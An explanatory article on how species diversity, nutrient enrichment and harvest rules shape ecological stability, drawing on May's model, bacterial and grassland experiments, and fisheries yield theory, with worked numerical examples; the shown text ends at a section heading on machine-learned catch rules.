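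According to *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities*, the main outcome of this work is that May's limit moves but does not disappear. Allesina and Tang found one potential exception. A community of any size could be stable if predators and prey affect each other strongly and evenly enough.

Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, gets a related result without random matrices. The method, which goes back to the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a measure of the total disturbance that always shrinks. The simplest adds up the squares of the species' distances from equilibrium. With this measure, only the imbalance between two species' effects on each other matters. If a predator gains 0.5 and its prey loses 0.5, the two effects cancel, as they would at 5 each. If the predator gains 0.9 and the prey loses 0.5, half the difference, 0.2, remains.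 The community is stable if the remainders, combined over the whole web, are too small to overcome the weakest self-regulation of any species.

This test can miss stable communities, so Thorne also describes versions that weight species differently or estimate the return rate. These versions can be used for communities where some species regulate themselves much more strongly than others, whereas May gave every species the same self-regulation. Thorne presents the method as a way to find which structures keep a growing community stable, and doesn't claim to negate May's results. The paper contains no field data and doesn't establish how the return rate changes as diversity increases.

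### Growth that favours rare species

Hatton, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity begets stability*, replace the logistic model, in which growth per head rises towards a fixed maximum as a population gets smaller. They assume that a population's total growth is proportional to its biomass raised to a power below 1. If the power is 3/4, a population that shrinks to a sixteenth of its size produces twice as much per head. Rare species therefore recover quickly, competitors don't exclude one another, and stability rises with diversity.

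Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, work out when this reversal happens. In their model, a species of size x produces new biomass in proportion to x^α and loses biomass to competitors in proportion to x^β. In the classic Lotka–Volterra model, α = β = 1, and a large enough community is always unstable. If α is smaller than β, a species that becomes rarer gains more biomass than it loses, so it recovers. Adding competitors makes every species rarer and strengthens this recovery in proportion to the number of competitors. The destabilizing effect of random differences between competitors grows only as the square root of that number. The recovery effect eventually outweighs it, so adding enough species makes an unstable community stable. This result holds when the powers differ slightly between species, but not when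 they differ a lot.

A manager using May's model might remove species to make a reserve more stable, while one using the model of Hatton and colleagues would expect removing species to destabilize it further. In McGill University's *Species diversity promotes ecosystem stability*, Hatton remarks that a small difference in growth is enough to reverse the predictions of decades of theory. Ratio-dependent feeding had a similar effect on the paradox of enrichment.

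Under the new growth rule, a population's growth per head increases without limit as the population approaches zero, so no species can ever go extinct. Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking sublinear growth*, argue that the coexistence comes from this unrealistic feature. When they gave rare species more realistic growth, greater diversity again led to competitive exclusion and extinctions. Measurements of how fast real populations grow when they are rare would help settle the dispute.

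### Bacteria in poor and rich media

Experiments with bacteria can vary both the number of species and the strength of their interactions. In *Strength of species interactions determines biodiversity and stability in microbial communities*, Ratzke, Barrere and Gore (2020) varied the strength by changing the nutrients. Their poor medium contained 0.1% yeast extract and 0.1% soytone, a soy-based nutrient. The rich medium also contained 1% glucose and 0.8% urea. When grown separately, 92 soil bacteria made the poor medium slightly more alkaline but made the rich medium much more acidic or much more alkaline.

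They then took eight species and tried to grow each one in the liquid left behind by each of the eight, which made 64 combinations. Liquid from the poor medium usually slowed growth, and adding fresh nutrients relieved the effect, so the bacteria had mainly been competing for food. Liquid from the rich medium often stopped growth completely, and fresh nutrients didn't help, because the bacteria had made the medium toxic, largely by changing its acidity. In 10 of the 64 combinations, however, the bacteria did relatively better in liquid from the rich medium.

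The researchers also grew all 28 pairs of the eight species for five days, moving a sample of each into fresh medium daily. Many pairs coexisted in the poor medium, but in the rich medium one species typically eliminated the other or both died out. Whole communities from compost, a flowerpot and a backyard behaved similarly. They kept more species and changed smoothly in the poor medium, but jumped between states with few species in the rich one. Adding a buffer, which resists changes in acidity, reduced the loss of species even though the medium was just as rich.

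Total biomass fluctuated more in the rich medium. Ratzke and colleagues measured the fluctuation by the standard deviation of biomass, which can rise just because there is more biomass, so the increase doesn't prove that temporal stability fell. But acidity and species composition also fluctuated more, which a larger average biomass can't easily explain. Both pairs of species and whole communities became less stable, so Ratzke and colleagues conclude that stronger interactions reduced both diversity and stability, and that the loss of diversity didn't cause the instability.

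Food therefore links abundance to stability in May's model. In the worked example, 200 species are below the threshold, at 0.89. If richer food raised σ from 0.2 to 0.3, the same 200 species would be well above it, at 1.34, and the community could support only about 111 species at a stable equilibrium. A manager could therefore cross the threshold by adding food, even while keeping the number of species constant. These numbers are only illustrative, because interactions among competing bacteria aren't evenly balanced between help and harm, as they are in May's model.

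In 2022 Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues varied the food and the number of species in bacterial communities of 2 to 48 species (MIT News, *What drives ecosystems to instability?*). With few species and weak interactions, all the species survived at steady numbers. With more species or richer food, some died out and the rest remained steady. When either increased further, the populations fluctuated persistently. Aparicio and Liu (2023), in *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, emphasize that communities generally lost species before they lost stability. May's model has no such intermediate stage, because it assumes that every species is present at equilibrium. It therefore leaves out a warning of instability that could be seen in the experiments by counting the surviving species.

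In a later experiment, reported in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) grew 17 different sets of 20 species in a rich medium. Every day they diluted each culture 30-fold and added a trace of all 20 species to mimic migration. Eight communities fluctuated and nine stabilized. The fluctuating ones kept about twice as many species, so diversity was associated with instability under the same conditions. None of the communities in a poor medium fluctuated, whether they started with 12 species or 20.

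The poor-medium communities were steadier but much easier to invade. A new species established itself in 56% of attempts, compared with 7% in the rich medium. Successful invaders changed the community more in the rich medium, where total biomass changed by a factor of 2.9 on average, compared with 1.15 in the poor medium. A manager who wanted both steady populations and resistance to invaders would therefore face a conflict over how much food to provide. In the poor medium, starting with 20 species instead of 12 reduced the invaders' success rate from 85% to 56%.

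The effect of diversity can also depend on conditions. *Revisiting the classical biodiversity–ecosystem functioning and stability relationships in microbial microcosms* describes a 2025 experiment with 1 to 16 species in which diversity made productivity more stable under normal conditions but not under starvation or salt stress. Under starvation, more diverse communities had higher death rates.

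Bacteria may be a poor guide to communities of long-lived organisms. In Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion* (2025), Jonathan Levine, an ecologist who wasn't involved in the research, doubts that such rapid fluctuations matter much in forests or grasslands, where trees and perennial grasses can live for decades. He thinks the fluctuations could be influential among insects and plankton, which have shorter generations.

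## Grassland plots with few and many species

Ecologists have been testing since the 1980s whether grassland plots with more species are more stable. They usually measure how stable a plot's total biomass is over time, whereas May's condition concerns whether every population returns to equilibrium. May suggested in 1973 that whole ecosystems would be more stable than the populations in them, but other ecologists overlooked the idea, as Tilman (1999) recounts in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*. In 1975 Goodman reviewed more than 200 papers and concluded that most of the evidence did not support a stabilizing effect of diversity. Many ecologists then treated diversity as irrelevant to stability for most of the next two decades.

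### The Cedar Creek experiments

David Tilman's group reopened the question at Cedar Creek, a research area in Minnesota. Their first experiment tested nitrogen fertilizer on 207 plots in four fields, and the different rates of nitrogen left the plots with different numbers of species. During a severe drought in 1988, the plots with more species kept a larger share of their biomass. From 1984 to 1997, total biomass also varied less from year to year in the more diverse plots, even when Tilman left out the drought years. However, the biomass of individual species varied more in those plots.

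Since nitrogen had created the differences in diversity, it might also have caused the differences in stability. The result held when Tilman adjusted for up to 20 other variables, but he conceded that any study that does not control diversity directly remains open to other explanations.

The group therefore set up a second experiment that controlled diversity directly. In 1994 they sowed 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species. They drew the species at random from a pool of 18 perennials and gave every plot the same total weight of seed. They weeded the plots three or four times a year, burned them every spring, and clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation every August. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) reports the results for 1996 to 2005, when growing-season rainfall varied more than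 twofold.

In the last five years of the decade, plots with 16 species averaged 2.8 times the biomass of plots with one species. Over the whole decade, the temporal stability of total biomass was about 70% higher in the most diverse plots than in single-species plots. But the more species a plot contained, the less stable each species was.

The 70% figure depends on how stability is measured. Biomass in the diverse plots grew over the decade, and steady growth raises the ordinary standard deviation, which makes a plot look less stable. Tilman and colleagues removed each plot's ten-year trend before calculating its stability. They also tried leaving the trend in and dividing the decade into periods of two or five years, and stability still rose with the number of species. An optimizer that used the raw standard deviation over a long period to measure instability would penalize a meadow's recovery.

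Temporal stability is the average divided by the standard deviation, so it can rise even when the swings get larger. If the average is 2.8 times as high on the diverse plots and stability is 1.7 times as high, the standard deviation would be about 1.6 times as large. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods. On the diverse plots, a farmer who kept as many cattle as the land could feed in an average year would have to buy more hay after a bad year, though the hay would be a smaller share of what the herd eats.

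### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

Most of the explanation is statistical. Suppose a plot has sixteen species, each averaging 10 grams per square metre with a standard deviation of 5 grams, or 50% of the mean. The total averages 160 grams. If the species fluctuate independently, their variances add up to 16 × 25 = 400, so the total has a standard deviation of √400 = 20 grams, or only 12.5% of its mean. In most years, some species do well while others do badly, and the differences partly cancel. Ecologists call this the averaging effect or, by analogy with investments, the portfolio effect.

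Plants in the same meadow share the same weather, so their good years tend to coincide. If every pair of species has a correlation of 0.2, each of the 240 ordered pairs adds a covariance of 0.2 × 25 = 5. The total variance becomes 400 + 1,200 = 1,600, and the total varies by 25%. For N equal species that each vary by v, with correlation ρ between every pair, the total varies by

v√((1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N).

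| Number of species | Variation of the total, independent species | Variation of the total, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 35% | 39% |
| 4 | 25% | 32% |
| 8 | 18% | 27% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 64 | 6% | 23% |

With a correlation of 0.2, adding species cannot bring the figure below v√ρ, or about 22%. The first few species provide most of the benefit, and going from 16 species to 64 would add very little steadiness.

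The example assumes that each species varies by 50% no matter how many others are present. In a meadow, species compete for space and nutrients, so each usually becomes scarcer as others arrive, and scarce populations tend to vary more relative to their average. Tilman describes this with a scaling rule in which a population's variance is proportional to its average raised to a power z. In the 168 plots, z was 1.60. If a single species varies by 50% and sixteen independent species then divide the same total biomass equally, each has a sixteenth of the single species' average but about a ninth of its standard deviation. Each species therefore varies by about 87%, while the total varies by about 22%.

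Going from one species to N multiplies the stability of the total by N^((z−1)/2) and the stability of each species by N^(z/2−1). When z is between 1 and 2, adding species makes the total steadier and each species less steady. Such values are common, and Tilman cites averages of 1.8 for 97 species of aphid and 1.5 for 263 species of moth.

For sixteen species and z = 1.60, the formula predicts that total biomass will be 2.3 times as stable as the biomass of a single species, compared with 1.7 times in the experiment. The formula assumes that the species are equally common and fluctuate independently, and real meadows are unlikely to satisfy either assumption. It also leaves out overyielding, in which total biomass increases with the number of species. Overyielding raises stability further by raising the average.

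Competition could also steady total biomass if some species expand when others decline. In the drought of 1988, several species at Cedar Creek became more abundant than they had ever been. Across the 207 plots, such compensation offset about a fifth of the species' combined variance. But it grew stronger with diversity in only one of the four fields and weaker in the other three, and it showed no trend with diversity in the 168 plots. Tilman and colleagues therefore attribute the greater stability of diverse plots to averaging and overyielding.

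### More biomass from fertilizer

Fertilizer can raise biomass without adding species. The Nutrient Network, a collaboration of ecologists who run the same experiment in grasslands around the world, tests fertilizer's other effects. In *Eutrophication weakens stabilizing effects of diversity in natural grasslands* (2014), Hautier, Seabloom and colleagues compared unfertilized plots with plots that received nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and micronutrients for three years, at 41 sites on five continents.

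Unfertilized plots with ten more species per square metre had about 32% higher temporal stability of biomass, but stability had no detectable relationship with the number of species in fertilized plots. Fertilizer generally raised average biomass, but in diverse plots it also made biomass more variable from year to year. For example, if the average rises by 30% and the standard deviation by 50%, temporal stability falls by 13%.

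Fertilized plots were less stable because the species that remained in diverse plots fluctuated more in step with one another. Fertilized plots also lost an average of 1.3 species per square metre, but contrary to the researchers' expectation, this loss didn't explain the lower stability. A manager who monitored only the number of species could therefore miss most of the drop in stability.

Hautier and colleagues attribute the stability of diverse unfertilized plots to asynchrony. This is compatible with the lack of a trend in compensation at Cedar Creek, because their measure of asynchrony also captures averaging. The measure is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the total to the square of the sum of the species' standard deviations. A plot with one species scores 0, and a plot with sixteen equal species scores 0.94 if they vary independently, without any compensation between them. If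 the correlation between species is 0.2, the sixteen-species plot scores 0.75.

Hautier, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *General destabilizing effects of eutrophication on grassland productivity at multiple spatial scales*, followed 42 sites for four to nine years. Fertilized plots produced more biomass, lost an average of 1.8 species per square metre and had lower temporal stability. Individual species were less stable in fertilized plots with greater diversity, a pattern not found in unfertilized plots. The researchers suggest that fertilizer may replace slow-growing, conservative species with fast-growing ones that fluctuate more. As in the earlier study, they found no evidence that the loss of species itself reduced stability, though they note that a longer experiment or a greater loss might reveal such an effect.

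The evidence on total biomass is mixed. *Multidimensional responses of grassland stability to eutrophication* (2023) covers 55 Nutrient Network sites and examines temporal stability, and resistance and recovery in unusually dry and wet seasons. Adding nutrients made the number and mix of species less stable over time and less resistant, but didn't affect the temporal stability or resistance of biomass. Managers at these sites might therefore see no conflict if they defined stability as steady hay production, but would see a clear one if they wanted the same plants to persist.

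Short trials may also understate the effects of fertilizer. Seabloom, Adler and colleagues (2021) found in *Increasing effects of chronic nutrient enrichment on plant diversity loss* that fertilizer's effects on diversity and productivity grew over time.

### Adding species or adding nutrients

On grassland plots like those at Cedar Creek, sowing more species increases total biomass and makes it more stable over time, with no reversal up to 16 species. But if "stable" means that each species keeps a steady population, stability conflicts with abundance from the start, because sowing more species makes each population less steady.

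Fertilizer is a riskier way to raise biomass. A planner who sowed 16 species and then fertilized the meadow could also lose some of the stability that the extra species had provided. Separate trials of sowing and fertilizing would not reveal this interaction. As in the paradox of enrichment, extra nutrients destabilize the system, but here no predator is necessary.

In natural grasslands, a planner may turn to fertilizer. In the 2014 study, plots with more species were steadier but had no more biomass on average. If sowing more species there raises only the stability score, a planner that gives most of the weight to abundance has little reason to do it. Fertilizer would raise the abundance score, and the planner could apply more of it every year.

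### Steadier over time but less resistant

Diversity can also increase one kind of stability while reducing another. Microbial communities studied by Pennekamp and colleagues were steadier over time but less resistant to warming when they had more species. The more diverse communities had more biomass, but they also lost a larger proportion of it, so having more to lose doesn't explain their lower resistance.

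Pfisterer and Schmid imposed an eight-week drought on grassland plots. According to Tilman and colleagues, plots lost the same proportion of biomass whatever their diversity, but diverse plots lost more grams because they had started with more. Pfisterer and Schmid took this greater loss as evidence that diversity reduces resistance, which holds if loss is measured in grams but not if it is measured as a percentage. The diverse plots had also been steadier in the four years before the drought.

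Pennekamp and colleagues also combined the two kinds of stability into one score. When they put both on a common scale and added them, the gain in temporal stability exactly cancelled the loss of resistance, so diversity made no difference to the score. They then converted each kind of stability with an S-shaped curve, so that values below a threshold added little to the score and values above it counted almost fully. Communities of intermediate diversity scored best when the threshold was low and worst when it was high.

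Suppose, to simplify, that as the number of species goes from one to six, temporal stability rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps while resistance falls from 1 to 0. A community of three species has 0.4 for temporal stability and 0.6 for resistance. If the pass mark for each is 0.3, this community passes on both, while communities of one or six species pass on only one. If the pass mark is 0.7, the three-species community fails on both, while those with one or six species still pass on one. An optimizer that maximizes the number of passes would therefore choose a balanced community under the lenient standard and an extreme one under the strict standard, even though the communities are the same.

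Kunze and colleagues measured how much stability comes from combining species. They grew five species of diatom, a kind of alga, alone and in mixtures, and exposed them to gradual warming, daily temperature swings or both. From each species' response when grown alone, they predicted how a mixture would respond if combining the species made no difference. On average, mixtures were more stable than predicted, but the benefit was greatest with two species and smaller with four or five. Under gradual warming, the more diverse mixtures were less stable than predicted. A smaller benefit doesn't necessarily mean a less stable mixture, since stability also depends on how each species responds on its own.

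The simulations suggest that the outcome depends on how similar the species are. When all the species grew best at the same temperature, close to that of their environment, the benefit increased with the number of species. When their preferred temperatures differed and competition was strong, the benefit varied widely and was sometimes negative. A planner who considered only the number of species could easily add the wrong ones.

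### Longer records and other organisms

The benefits of diversity in planted grasslands tend to grow with time. At Cedar Creek, the number of species affected stability more strongly in the second five years than in the first. *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* (2022) reports the same pattern and describes how species turnover and local selection can lead neighbouring plants to use different resources. *Effects of plant diversity on productivity strengthen over time* (2024) combines 65 grassland and forest experiments. In the grasslands, as the effect on biomass grew, so did the gains among species that use resources conservatively. If fertilizer causes other species to replace these, as Hautier and colleagues suggest, it could remove a benefit that a short trial would miss.

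*Cross‐Taxa Analysis of Long‐Term Data Reveals a Positive Biodiversity‐Stability Relationship* (2025) found that animal communities with more species tended to be more stable, but the strength and statistical significance of the relationship varied among groups. The correlations were 0.55 for moths, 0.51 for butterflies and 0.26 for large mammals.

*Relationships of temperature and biodiversity with stability of natural aquatic food webs* (2023) reports that diversity had no consistent effect on stability in 19 plankton food webs. Webs with more species had higher temporal stability but scored lower on a measure of how quickly slightly different states of the food web converge. This pattern is closer to May's result than the grassland findings are, perhaps because the webs include predators and prey as well as competitors.

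The finding that diversity makes populations of individual species less stable depends partly on how researchers measure diversity and stability. *Reconciling links between diversity and population stability across global plant communities* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in these measures.

### Sampling, artificial plots and scale

Random planting can create a sampling effect, in which diverse plots produce more just because they are more likely to contain the most productive species. At Cedar Creek, a plot with 16 of the 18 species had an 89% chance of containing any particular one, compared with about 6% for a single-species plot. But Tilman, Reich and colleagues found in *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment* that many of the diverse plots produced more than even the best single-species plot, which one outstanding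 species couldn't account for.

That comparison concerns biomass, and a diverse plot might also be steady because it happens to contain a steady species. Tilman and colleagues tested for this indirectly by accounting for which broad groups of plants were present. The number of species still had a positive effect on stability. So did root mass, probably because roots store nutrients and energy for bad years. Plots with legumes, which enrich the soil with nitrogen, were somewhat less stable.

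Critics also question whether planted, weeded plots resemble natural grasslands, where soil, climate and land use determine which species live together. In 2014, Hautier and colleagues compared their 41 natural grasslands with BIODEPTH, a set of planted experiments at eight European sites, and found a similar relationship between diversity and stability in both. Nobody controlled the number of species at the natural sites, so some unmeasured condition could have influenced both diversity and stability there. Because the two kinds of evidence have different flaws, their agreement makes the stabilizing effect more credible than either would alone. The increase in average biomass lacks this support because it appeared at Cedar Creek but not in the natural grasslands.

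Plot size is a harder problem, because most of these measurements come from a few square metres, while a rancher cares about the hay from a whole pasture. In 2020 Hautier and colleagues therefore added together the biomass of three plots at each site. Where unfertilized plots differed more in their species, their good and bad years coincided less, which steadied the combined total. Fertilizer almost eliminated the link between differences in species and differences in timing, even though it hadn't made the plots more alike. Three plots are still a tiny part of a pasture, and extrapolating to much larger areas is risky because soil and climate vary along with diversity. Tilman warns against attributing patterns across broad gradients of soil and climate to diversity.

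## Fisheries run for the largest steady catch

A fishing agency may have a simpler instruction than the manager of a meadow, which is to take as much fish as possible every year, forever. Abundance here means the catch, not the number of fish left in the sea, and "forever" is meant to protect stability. Fisheries scientists expressed this goal as the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that a population's own growth can replace indefinitely. The United Nations included it in the law of the sea in 1982.

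### Finding the maximum

The simplest derivation uses logistic growth, which the prey followed in the paradox of enrichment. A stock of N tonnes grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K),

where r is now the growth rate when fish are scarce and K is the carrying capacity. A small stock grows slowly because it has few parents, and a large one because it is crowded. The slope of the growth curve, r − 2rN/K, reaches zero at N = K/2. Putting K/2 back into the formula gives a maximum growth of rK/4.

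If a stock has an intrinsic growth rate r of 0.4 per year and a carrying capacity K of 1,000 tonnes, the largest steady catch is 100 tonnes a year, taken from a stock of 500 tonnes. An agency that sets a fixed quota of 100 tonnes takes exactly what the stock replaces each year at that size.

Now suppose that a bad year reduces the stock to 450 tonnes. It grows by only 99 tonnes a year, while the boats still take 100. The shortfall is tiny at first, so the stock takes 25 years to fall to 400 tonnes, but it is gone 20 years after that. A survey with a typical error of 10% could easily miss the early decline, and the recorded catch would stay at 100 tonnes a year until the stock was almost gone.

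With a quota of 90, growth matches the catch at two stock sizes, 658 and 342. The larger size is stable, because a stock above it shrinks towards it and a stock between the two sizes grows towards it. A stock below 342 falls to zero. A disaster would have to kill 48% of a stock of 658 to bring it that low, so giving up a tenth of the catch leaves a wide safety margin. For a quota of Q, the two sizes are 500 ± 500√(1 − Q/100). Because of the square root, the first small cut in the quota below 100 widens the gap between them more than any later cut of the same size.

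### Slower recovery and wider swings

Fishing also slows a stock's recovery even when the stock stays well above the danger line. Beddington and May (1977), in *Harvesting natural populations in a randomly fluctuating environment*, argued that the harder people fish a population, the longer it takes to recover from a disturbance, and that the yield varies more as it approaches the maximum. They expected both effects to be worse under fixed quotas than under fixed effort, where the same boats fish for the same number of days each year.

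The worked example shows the same pattern. If fixed effort removes a constant share E of the stock each year, the stock settles at K(1 − E/r) and its return rate is r − E. Under a fixed quota Q, the return rate is r√(1 − Q/100).

| Catch per year | Stable stock | Danger line under a quota | Return rate, fixed quota | Return rate, fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
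| 50 | 854 | 146 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 75 | 750 | 250 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 658 | 342 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 99 | 550 | 450 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.20 |

If the stock falls by a tenth under fixed fishing effort, the catch falls by a tenth too, which helps the stock recover. Under a fixed quota, the tonnage caught stays the same even though there are fewer fish.

A stock that recovers slowly fluctuates more because it is still recovering from one bad year when the next arrives. For small fluctuations, the stock's standard deviation divided by its average is about s/√(2R), where s is the strength of the random disturbances to growth and R is the return rate. With s = 0.1, this ratio is 11% for an unfished stock, 16% under fixed effort at the maximum yield, and 20% under a fixed quota of 90, even though the quota catches less.

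Fishing harder than the largest steady catch requires is worse by every measure. An effort of 0.3 catches 75 tonnes a year from a stock of 250 tonnes. The return rate is 0.1, and the catch varies by 22%. An effort of 0.1 catches the same amount from a stock of 750 tonnes, and the catch varies by 13%.

An agency that inherits an overfished stock can therefore increase both the long-run catch and the return rate by reducing effort. Cutting effort from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the catch from 75 to 100 and doubles the return rate. Cutting it further, to 0.1, raises the return rate again but brings the catch back down to 75. The catch is largest at a stock of 500. MPI's *Operational Guidelines for Harvest Strategy Standard* (2011), written for New Zealand's fisheries, likewise describes use and sustainability as compatible goals when a stock is below the size that gives the maximum yield, and as conflicting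 goals when it is above that size.

An optimizer that only maximizes the sustained catch stops at this turning point, because a larger or smaller stock would yield less. This is also the least stable point on the Pareto frontier, which runs from a stock of 500 to one of 1,000. The growth curve is nearly flat there, so a slightly larger stock adds stability with little loss of catch. A stock of 550 yields 99 tonnes, so the agency could keep 10% more fish in the sea by giving up 1% of the catch, but an optimizer scored only on catch would not make that trade.

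Real populations can respond differently. In some species, a large stock produces so few surviving young that the population drops below its equilibrium. In *A theory of stochastic harvesting in stochastic environments*, Jonzén, Ripa and Lundberg (2002) found that how variable harvesting affects fluctuations depends on whether the population overshoots in this way and whether good and bad years come in runs.

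### A steady catch or a steady stock

Agencies generally fix either the catch, the share of the stock that boats may take, or the stock that must remain after fishing. If a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 40 tonnes in a bad year and 160 in a good one, the fishing season opens with 540 or 660 tonnes.

| Rule | Catch after bad growth | Catch after good growth | Stock left after bad growth | Stock left after good growth |
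|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 100 | 100 | 100 | 440 | 560 |
| Fixed share of one sixth | 90 | 110 | 450 | 550 |
| Fixed remaining stock of 500 | 40 | 160 | 500 | 500 |

The weather varies by the same amount in every row, and the rule only determines whether the stock or the catch varies with it. Hilker and Liz (2020) describe leaving a fixed stock as the opposite of taking a fixed quota, with taking a fixed share in between. "Stable" could mean a steady catch or a steady stock, and an agency that pursues one gives up some of the other.

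Leaving the same amount of fish in the water each year tends to give the largest average catch, because it keeps the population near the size at which it grows fastest. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Dynamic Programming in Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) restates a theorem that this rule is optimal for a fluctuating stock under certain conditions. But if poor growth leaves the stock below that amount, the rule closes the fishery for the year, so fishing towns can't rely on a steady catch.

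A fixed quota low enough to be safe in every year is usually too low compared with what a varying catch could average, according to the National Research Council's *Improving Fish Stock Assessments* (1998). In *Evaluating the Sustainability of a Cisco Fishery in Thunder Bay, Ontario*, Fisch, Bence and colleagues (2019) simulated 51 harvest rules for cisco, a Lake Superior fish that has occasional very good breeding years. Rules that fixed the size of the catch gave steadier but much smaller yields than rules that fixed the share of the stock caught. Reducing the share when the stock was low increased the yield and lowered the risk of a small spawning stock, but made the catch vary more from year to year. Fisch and colleagues add that earlier research hasn't identified a best rule for fisheries in general.

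Some objectives put a price on uneven catches. The National Research Council gives the formula

(1 − p) × average catch − p × standard deviation of the catch,

where a larger p means a greater dislike of variation. The formula includes both abundance and a kind of stability, but not the stability of the stock. Raising p pushes an optimizer towards a fixed quota, the rule that leaves the stock to absorb every bad year.

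In *Comparing alternative harvest strategies to address robustness to recruitment variability and uncertainty*, Zahner, Goethel and colleagues (2025) simulated ten harvest rules for sablefish, a long-lived Alaskan species. They ran each rule 200 times over 75 years in each of three scenarios for how many young fish would join the stock. Alaska's current rule, which sets a fixed fishing rate and lowers it when the spawning stock is low, had the highest average catch, 24,800 tonnes a year. It also had the smallest average spawning stock, 108,000 tonnes, compared with 287,000 without fishing.

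One variant kept the current rule but let the catch change by no more than 5% a year, which made catches much steadier. In a scenario with 20 years of very few young fish, however, the limit delayed necessary cuts in the catch. The spawning stock fell below the collapse threshold after 7 years, the fastest of any rule, compared with 11 years under a more cautious one. Most of that difference probably comes from the cautious rule's lower fishing rate, since Zahner and colleagues describe the collapses under limits on yearly change as only slightly faster. The limit also slowed the return to heavy fishing afterwards, so the stock recovered a little sooner. Zahner and colleagues suggest limiting only the increases, so that catches can still fall quickly.

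A cap of 25,000 tonnes on the yearly catch did better. It kept the average catch within 5% of the current rule's, made catches much steadier, and left a larger spawning stock. The current rule was therefore some way from the best available compromise, since the agency could gain a good deal of both kinds of stability with only a small loss of catch. A tighter cap of 15,000 tonnes protected the stock even more but reduced the average catch by about 40%.

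Fixed fishing effort can also be riskier than taking a fixed share of the stock. When a stock shrinks, the fish often gather in a smaller area and the boats follow them, so each day of fishing removes a larger share of what is left. The National Research Council cites the Peruvian anchoveta, a small fish related to the anchovy, as an example.

### The collapse of northern cod

The catch limit for northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador was 266,000 tonnes in 1988. In 1992 the Canadian government stopped commercial fishing, which eliminated 30,000 jobs, and it did not fully lift the ban until 2024. These figures come from Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism*, which summarizes reporting by Forward (2026) in *In cod we trust*.

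Canada's official target was more cautious than maximum sustainable yield, though people often tell the story as a failure of that approach. From the late 1970s, Canada aimed for a fishing rate known as F0.1, which is deliberately lower than the rate that gets the greatest weight of fish from each generation. But scientists overestimated the stock, so boats took a much larger share than the target allowed.

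According to the National Research Council, assessments of Canadian cod relied partly on how much boats caught for a given effort. As the stock contracted, boats concentrated on the remaining fish and kept their catches up, so the estimates fell more slowly than the stock did. The council also cites northern cod between 1978 and 1985, when overestimates made a recovering stock look more promising than it was.

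In the worked example, a rule that takes 15% of the stock is safe. The stock settles at 625 tonnes and the catch at about 94. If the agency's estimate is always double the true stock, its boats take 30% and the stock settles at 250 tonnes. An estimate that stays at 625 tonnes while the stock declines is more dangerous, because 15% of that estimate is a fixed quota of about 94 tonnes. That quota has a danger line at 375 tonnes, and a run of bad years could carry the stock below it while the agency believed it was following a cautious rule.

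Northern cod is therefore better evidence of mismeasurement than of a conflict between goals. But the two are connected, because a target near the maximum leaves less room for error. In simulations by the National Research Council, larger errors in the stock estimates reduced the average catch under every rule tested, and the loss was greater when one year's error carried over into the next.

In June 2026 Canada's fisheries department placed the northern cod stock in its "healthy zone" and raised the catch limit from 38,000 tonnes to just under 60,000, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026). The new limit is less than a quarter of the 1988 limit. Dwan Street, president of the fishers' union, told VOCM that the increase keeps the harvest at 12% of the stock, while Goodlede puts it at 5% to 7%. If the share is constant, a 55% rise in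 one year is how the rule should work, and the limit would have to be cut just as sharply if the stock fell.

### From target to limit

Biologists had been criticizing maximum sustained yield as a target for years by the time of the cod collapse. Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, argued that it set catches too high and put less productive populations at risk. Boats often catch several populations together. In the worked example, an effort of 0.2 gives the maximum yield when r is 0.4, but the same effort would wipe out a slower-growing population with r = 0.15 caught in the same nets. Larkin also pointed out that an agency cannot maximize the yield of every species at once when some of them eat others, and that the greatest weight of fish isn't necessarily what benefits people most.

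Replacing yield with profit doesn't guarantee a safer objective. *Sustainable and Optimal Harvesting in a Seasonally Harvested Fishery* (2026) cites the mathematician Colin Clark's result that maximizing profit can drive a population extinct when the discount rate exceeds the population's growth rate. If whales grow in number by at most 4% a year and investments earn 7%, an owner may make more by catching all the whales now and investing the proceeds, provided the last ones are cheap enough to catch. The National Research Council notes that the United States government required a 7% discount rate in the analyses that accompany fishery plans. At that rate, a catch 68 years from now is worth about 1% of the same catch today, so even an objective with no end date gives little weight to catches more than a human lifetime away.

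Defenders of the maximum generally reply that it should be a limit, not a target. An agency would aim for a larger stock and a lower fishing rate, such as a catch of 90 from a stock of 658 in the worked example. Unlike an open-ended goal, a limit can be satisfied completely, and the agency then has no reason to push harder. But the National Research Council found that for many depleted stocks, agencies had come to treat the thresholds meant to define overfishing as targets, which left no buffer for an overestimate or a bad year.

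The maximum isn't a reliable limit for every stock either. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* accepts it as a limit for populations that decline smoothly to a new equilibrium under fishing. Others fluctuate, either naturally or because they are fished, and have no single maximum catch that they can sustain. For these stocks, the paper recommends setting harvest rates from their surplus growth averaged over many years.

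### Catch rules found by machine learning

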